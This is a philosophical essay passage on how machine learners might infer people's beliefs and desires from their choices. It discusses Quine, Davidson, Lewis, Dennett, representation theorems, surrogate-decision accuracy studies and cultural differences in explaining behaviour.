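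The best evidence for general learning is that successive models have improved. OpenAI's o3 did far better on the food-truck task than GPT-4o, and GPT-5 played the inspection game as well as people did, without the instruction that GPT-4.1 had needed. Some of the models' weaknesses are where this view predicted them, with silent pictures and with the habits of one unfamiliar customer. Liu's models also shared a human misconception, as we would expect of models that learn from human text. The failure on Ullman's transparent-bag test was clear and would count against the view, but the model tested dated from early 2023. Uneven results with keys and settings suggest that the problem has since shrunk but not disappeared.

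The strongest result for the choice-only view is that simple pattern-fitting learned the simulated customers' tastes more reliably than GPT-5 did. Defenders of the view can fairly say that a firm with a long, clean record of a customer's purchases may not need a theory of mind. However, the conditions suited pattern-fitting, because the new problems were of the same kind as the old ones and the customers never erred. A program that fitted a pattern to just four of the colleague's meals, three of them forced by circumstances, would have ordered soup for her party.

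## Whether human attribution is the right standard

Most of the tests of machine learners measured how closely the learners agreed with people. A machine with a perfect score would attribute the same beliefs and desires to Ben as most observers would. Whether it would be right about Ben depends on what makes an attribution true. Some philosophers hold that a person's beliefs and desires are whatever a good interpreter would find in him, so a machine that interpreted him equally well would have nothing more to discover. Others hold that Ben's desires are facts about Ben, which observers can only guess at.

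### Translating "gavagai"

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator writes down "rabbit" and tests the guess. The speaker agrees to the word when another rabbit appears and rejects it when an owl appears. But this evidence supports "undetached rabbit part" equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, Quine thought that observable behaviour must settle any fact about meaning. Since behaviour fits both translations, he concluded that there is no fact about which one is right, not just that the translator cannot find it out.

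Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and reward functions resembles Quine's argument, but they concluded that a learner needs further assumptions, whereas Quine concluded that nothing was missing. Armstrong came closer to Quine when discussing his own story of the alien Alice. He wrote that a system's preferences are an interpretation of the system, not a fact about it, though he added that most interpretations are stupid and that no easy one derives preferences from the state of a brain.

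Donald Davidson, Quine's student, asked how interpretation can begin. What a speaker says depends on what her words mean and on what she believes, and the interpreter knows neither. If she says "Es regnet" while it is raining, he can take the sentence to mean that it is raining only if he assumes that she has noticed the rain. Under Davidson's principle of charity, he makes such assumptions. He treats her as a rational person whose beliefs and desires are more or less like his own, except where attributing a false belief to her makes her easier to understand.

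Charity does not always narrow the choice to one interpretation. Suppose a woman calls emeralds "blue". She may use "blue" to mean green, or she may mean blue and be wrong about emeralds. Davidson thought that either interpretation was acceptable if the interpreter used it consistently, much as one can measure temperature in Fahrenheit or centigrade.

The comparison with temperature works when the choice between interpretations makes no practical difference, since anyone can convert a forecast from one scale to the other. But "Ben enjoys a weekly cake" and "Ben is trying to give up cake" are not interchangeable, because a helpful machine would act differently on each. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson discuss the same problem in *Radical interpretation and decision theory* (2021), noting that several critics doubt that the indeterminacy in Davidson's theory is as superficial as he sometimes suggested.

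### Lewis's six principles

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis proposed six principles to guide the interpreter.

| Principle | What the interpreter should do |
|---|---|
| Charity | Give Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, which are roughly the interpreter's own, with allowance for his circumstances |
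| Rationalization | Give him beliefs and desires that provide good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | Assume that he is willing to assert only what he thinks very probably true |
| Generativity | Give his sentences meanings that follow from a limited set of simple rules |
| Manifestation | Give him attitudes that can show in his behaviour, especially in how he uses language |
| Triangle | Give him the same meanings and attitudes whatever language the interpreter speaks |

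These principles can conflict. Suppose Ben buys a cake every Saturday but says he is trying to give up cake. Rationalization favours the interpretation that he wants a weekly treat, since the purchase then serves his wants, while Truthfulness favours taking him at his word. Most people would probably believe Ben because they know how hard it is to resist cake, but none of the six principles includes that knowledge. Lewis expected that no two radically different interpretations could satisfy all six perfectly, and thought that finding two would show that some principles were missing. He accepted milder indeterminacy, such as in "the confused desires of the compulsive thief".

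Lewis uses the interpreter to ask which facts fix Karl's desires, and he does not take those desires to depend on anybody's opinion of them. According to the philosopher Edward Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation*, Lewis held that beliefs and desires are whichever states come close enough to playing the roles that everyday psychology gives them. Ordinary people expect others to be roughly rational but know that they make mistakes, so an observer can be wrong about Karl even by the standard of everyday psychology. We saw that both people and language models tend to interpret people's choices as almost perfectly rational. Lewis warned against over-rationalising, so he would have counted some of these judgements as errors.

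### Dennett's stance and the ideal interpreter

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We predict a pot on a burner from the laws of physics (the physical stance) and an alarm clock from what its designer made it to do (the design stance). For a person or a chess computer, it usually works better to attribute beliefs and goals (the intentional stance). Dennett claimed that being predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. On this view, Ben believes that the can holds tuna if that belief occurs in the most predictive interpretation of his behaviour.

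Dennett thought that when two interpretations predict equally well, there is no further fact about which of them is true. He wrote that one sometimes turns out to be much better in the end, but that we shouldn't "count on it".

The philosopher Alex Byrne's *Interpretivism* defines interpretivism as the view that the truth about someone's beliefs and desires cannot differ from the judgement of an ideal interpreter. Byrne finds versions of this view in Dennett and Davidson. He describes the interpreter in Dennett's version as someone who uses ordinary human methods but never misapplies them. She has unlimited concentration, knows all the relevant facts that are not about minds, and can watch film of the person from hidden cameras.

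This is a much higher standard than the one in the experiments. Baker and colleagues compared their model with the average rating of sixteen people who had watched a triangle representing a student on the way to lunch. An interpretationist should ask whether those people would have kept their ratings after seeing more of the student and thinking again. She should want a machine to learn the principles behind human judgements and apply them more carefully than people do, because a machine that learned only the judgements would also learn the hasty ones.

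### Working back from choices

Decision theory once seemed to offer a way to recover a person's beliefs and desires without relying on an interpreter's judgement. A representation theorem shows that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, there are numbers for her beliefs and desires such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected value. One condition is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. In the strongest theorems, only one set of numbers fits, apart from the choice of scale.

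The first such theorem came from Frank Ramsey, in an essay published in 1931, after his death. In simplified form, his method infers a person's beliefs and desires from her choices, without asking her about either. We start with an event that Karla thinks is as likely as not, which we can recognise because she doesn't mind which side of a bet on it carries the better prize. Call her best prize 100 and her worst 0. If she is equally willing to take a third prize or a bet on that event between the best and the worst, the third prize is worth 50 to her. With more bets we can put a value on every prize. To learn how likely she thinks rain is, we find the prize she is as willing to take as a bet that gives her the best prize if it rains and the worst if it doesn't. If that prize is worth 30, she thinks there is a 30% chance of rain.

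If this worked in general, a learner could overcome the difficulties with Ben's anchovies by watching enough choices. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that existing theorems do not make this possible, because each one leaves several interpretations open, applies to nobody, or needs information that an observer cannot get from physical facts.

The theorem for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis and Davidson both admired, leaves several interpretations open. In Jeffrey's theory, how welcome a person finds a piece of news is the average value of the outcomes it leaves possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Here are two interpretations, with invented numbers, of how Karla thinks about her job.

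| Outcome | Interpretation 1: likelihood | Interpretation 1: value | Interpretation 2: likelihood | Interpretation 2: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 30% | 3 | 45% | 2 |
| No change | 40% | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| Dismissal | 30% | −3 | 15% | −6 |

Both interpretations rank every piece of news in the same order. For example, the news that she will not be dismissed is worth 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, on the first interpretation and 0.9 / 0.85, or about 1.1, on the second. On both, it is less welcome than a promotion and more welcome than no change. So even if we knew all her preferences between pieces of news, we could not tell whether she thinks a promotion is more likely than no change. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's own example is whether Karla thinks snow in London and a successful career are more likely than snow in Copenhagen and a successful career.

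The difference matters when a machine has more accurate odds than she does. Suppose it correctly estimates that if she applied for a new post, she would have a 60% chance of promotion and a 40% chance of dismissal. On the first interpretation, applying is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6, so she should apply. On the second, it is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2, so she should stay where she is. We could find out which is right by telling her the odds and watching what she does, but only if we assume that she believes us.

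Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem does fix the beliefs and desires, but it requires Karla to have preferences about impossible acts. For every outcome, there must be an act that brings it about whatever happens. If she thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone, she must rank an act that has the same result whether the meteorite does so or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. No choice could reveal how she ranks it. Even a recent version that needs only two such acts has this problem.

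Other theorists add information that choices don't provide. James Joyce's theorem starts with facts about which things Karla thinks are more likely than others, but these facts are part of what the interpreter is trying to find out. Richard Bradley adds her preferences between conditional statements. For example, she might rather learn that there will be white wine if there is chicken than that there will be beer if there is beef. We can watch her choose between chicken with wine and beef with beer, but no choice between meals would reveal her preference between the two conditionals. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson accept that someone may find a theorem without these problems, but think it unlikely.

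### What a choice reveals about other options

Another objection is that all these theorems assume we already know the person's preferences. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, argues that choices do not reveal them. When someone chooses, we see only what she ranked highest. To find out how she ranks the rest, economists ask what she would have chosen if her favourite had not been available. But she would choose differently because she had noticed that her favourite was unavailable, and noticing this might change her other beliefs too.

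Elliott gives the example of Karl cycling along a path when another cyclist comes towards him in his lane. Karl would rather change lanes than continue and let the other cyclist go round him, and he would rather continue than stop. If he discovers that he cannot change lanes, he may reason that the other cyclist probably can't either, and stop. An observer who took this as evidence of his original preferences would wrongly conclude that he preferred stopping to continuing.

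The observer knows exactly which options Karl has, but wrongly assumes that his beliefs would be the same whichever options he had. The learner in Ben's office made a different mistake, using the wrong list of options because it did not know whether there was coffee.

Elliott also rejects Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's claim that these problems refute Lewis, because Lewis never relied on the theorems. Lewis would consider how Karl would behave if his experiences had been different. Karl may be afraid of clowns even if he never meets one, because he would run away if he did. Lewis argued that radically different beliefs and desires would fit even complete knowledge of this kind equally well. He therefore required the interpreter to prefer attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived Karl's life. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this is a normative assumption. The failure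 of the theorems is thus a bigger problem for a learner that uses only choices than for one that starts with assumptions about what people reasonably want and believe.

### Wants that nobody sees

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume realism, the view that there is a fact about what Karla wants and that an interpreter succeeds only by finding it. On this view, if two interpretations fit all the evidence, the evidence is not enough to settle what she wants, and one of the interpretations may still be false.

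Byrne gives an example that supports this view. You are walking alone in a forest and notice a rabbit in the grass. You think "a rabbit", go back to thinking about philosophy, and forget the animal before you get home. You never showed any sign of seeing it. It seems clear that you briefly believed there was a rabbit ahead, but an interpreter who watched your every movement could not tell. Wants can be just as private. Ben might wish for a moment that he had learned the violin, tell nobody and never think of it again.

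An interpretationist could reply that the ideal interpreter also knows what people would have done in other circumstances. For example, if you had met a rabbit hunter a minute later, you might have told him. Byrne answers that ordinary observers know very little about this, so an interpreter who knew all of it would no longer be an idealised version of them. But he objects only to the claim that an interpreter's judgement could never differ from the truth, and leaves open whether behaviour, including what people would do, ultimately determines what they believe.

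One of Armstrong's readers defended realism from personal experience, arguing that they knew their own preferences, so a perfect simulation of their brain must contain that information. Armstrong replied that somebody would still have to identify the relevant parts of the brain or label what they do. The reader agreed that the argument only moved the problem to finding whichever part of the brain has the feeling of having values.

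Even so, the reader's point gives a realist a reason to ask people what they want and to take the answer more seriously than a bystander's opinion. I may not know why I want a cigarette, or whether I will give in, but I usually know that I want one. My answer is still fallible evidence, because I can deceive myself and because answering a question about next year requires a prediction as well as a report.

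### How accurate human attribution is

Another of Armstrong's readers proposed first measuring how well people predict their best friends and how well they predict strangers from other cultures. The food-truck experiments cannot provide this measurement, as we saw, but medicine comes closer. When a patient is too ill to decide, doctors usually ask a close relative what the patient would have wanted, and researchers can test such predictions in advance.

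David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined the results of sixteen such studies in 2006. Patients said which treatments they would want in various hypothetical situations, and the people who would decide for them predicted their answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the predictions were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen who would decide, or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

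Tossing a coin would correctly predict a patient's choice between accepting and refusing a treatment half the time. A later preliminary analysis by the same researchers suggested that a rule based on what most people want in a given situation could predict these choices about as well as relatives do. Other studies have found that relatives tend to err towards what they would want for themselves.

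An example with assumed numbers shows what a learner should make of this. Suppose that 30% of patients in Ruth's condition would want a ventilator. Her son says that she would. If relatives are right 68% of the time, whichever the patient wants, the two explanations of his answer compare as follows:

- Ruth wants the ventilator and he is right: 0.30 × 0.68 = 0.204
- Ruth does not want it and he is wrong: 0.70 × 0.32 = 0.224

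The probability that she wants it has risen from 30% to about 48%. This is a large change, but a machine that matched the son's judgement would still be wrong slightly more often than not.

These studies count the patient's own answer as the truth, as a realist with some trust in self-knowledge would. But the situations are hypothetical, and when researchers repeat such questions months later, a substantial minority of patients answer differently. Part of the 32% may therefore come from patients who had not made up their minds. An interpretationist could add that a worried relative with a questionnaire is far from an ideal interpreter. On this view, relatives make mistakes because they lack evidence or misuse it, not because good interpretation can miss the truth.

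In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on a patient's own writings and past choices to predict what treatment she would want. If researchers tested such a model against relatives' predictions, it would have to repeat the relatives' mistakes to get a perfect score, so they would need to test it against what patients themselves say.

### How far people agree

People also disagree about how to explain behaviour. In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller asked Americans and Indian Hindus, both adults and children, to describe and explain good and bad things that people they knew had done. American adults referred more often to the person's general character, and Indian adults more often to the circumstances, such as the person's duties and relationships. Young children in the two groups differed little, and the difference grew with age, which suggests that people learn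 these habits of explanation from their culture.

In one of Miller's stories, a lawyer's motorcycle crashed, injuring his passenger. He took the passenger to hospital and left for court without waiting to find out how serious the injury was. A machine that explains this by his character may infer that he cares more about his career than about other people. If it explains his leaving by his duty to a client, it may infer that he would rather have stayed. It would then offer him very different help, perhaps by asking the court for a delay.

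This is a problem for the idea that charity fixes the right interpretation. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that three charitable people with different beliefs and desires would interpret Karla in three different ways. A realist can treat the American and Indian explanations as rival hypotheses and look for evidence, for instance by asking the lawyer whether he phoned the hospital from court, though both explanations may be partly right.

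People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, as a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais shows. One ticket out of a hundred will be drawn, and you choose first between A and B, then between C and D.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| B | nothing | £5 million | £1 million |
| C | £1 million | £1 million | nothing |
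| D | nothing | £5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain, and D to C, because the chances of winning are almost equal and D pays more. This violates one of Savage's axioms. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they should not affect either choice. The remaining tickets pay the same under A as under C, and the same under B as under D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

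In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people problems of this kind, along with arguments for and against the axiom, and let them reconsider. Few of those who had violated it changed their minds. A learner that assumes the axiom will treat their choices as errors to correct, while one that allows a taste for certainty will treat them as preferences. Both assumptions have able defenders, so asking people in general which choices are mistakes would not settle which assumption the learner should make.

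People also judge their own rationality differently from other people's. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross reported in 2002 that people rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American, a tendency they called the bias blind spot. A learner that relies on people to label errors will therefore find too few if they label their own choices, and probably more if they label each other's, including some that the person who made the choice would call a preference. Neither method gives the true number of errors.

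### When attributions conflict

Suppose Ruth's daughter says Ruth would refuse the ventilator, while Ruth's son still says she would accept it. For a realist, if Ruth has a view, at least one of them is wrong. If they are equally accurate and formed their opinions independently, their answers cancel out and the probability returns to 30%. The learner should then look for more evidence, such as what Ruth said when a friend was in intensive care. If one of them has judged her better in the past, the learner should give that person's opinion more weight.

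An interpretationist would also look for more evidence, because a good interpretation has to fit everything Ruth has done and would do. But the interpretationist and the realist disagree about what to do if the two interpretations still fit equally well once all the evidence is in. On Dennett's view, there is then no fact about which one is correct, so giving each a probability of 50% would be misleading, since it suggests that one is true and the learner does not know which.

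In practice, a machine can often avoid deciding between them by acting only where all the acceptable interpretations agree. In Karla's case, the first interpretation favours applying for the new post if the chance of promotion is above 50%, and the second if it is above 75%. Both therefore favour staying if the chance is below 50% and applying if it is above 75%. Between those figures, the machine should tell her the odds and leave the decision to her. This policy is sensible on both philosophical views, but it depends on which interpretations the machine counts as acceptable. If it included the interpretation that Ben hates everything he does, the interpretations would never all agree on an action.

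The policy is harder to follow when there is no safe way to wait. A doctor must either start the ventilator or not. If family members disagree and there is nobody left to ask, someone needs a rule for deciding, and neither account of what makes an attribution true provides one.

### When there is nothing settled to find

Ruth may never have thought about ventilators. A realist can accept that she may in fact have no settled preference about them. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson allow this kind of indeterminacy, as long as it is in the person's attitudes and not merely in our evidence about them. So although realists and interpretationists disagree about what an unresolved conflict means, both need a learner that can distinguish "she has not decided" from "I don't know what she has decided".

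Standard preference learners handle this poorly because they give every option a number even when a person cannot weigh the options against each other. If Ben chooses a job in the city half the time and one in the country the other half, the Boltzmann formula implies that he values them equally, though he may be torn. One way to tell is to make one option slightly better. If he values the two jobs equally, an extra £100 a year in the city should make the city job better. If he is torn, it probably won't help him decide. A learner that can represent only definite values will treat his continued hesitation as noise and lower its estimate of β, as if he chose carelessly.

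Asking Ben raises a further problem, because the question can help create the preference. If an assistant asks him, "Wouldn't you miss your friends in the country?", he may decide on the city and mean it. The assistant's prediction that he prefers the city then becomes true. A realist can say that he had no such preference before the question, and an interpretationist can say that the earlier evidence did not support one. But once he has made up his mind, both would count the attribution as correct, and neither view by itself implies that the assistant did anything wrong. To object that the assistant led him to his answer, we need a principle about how a machine may influence people, as well as an account of what makes attributions true.
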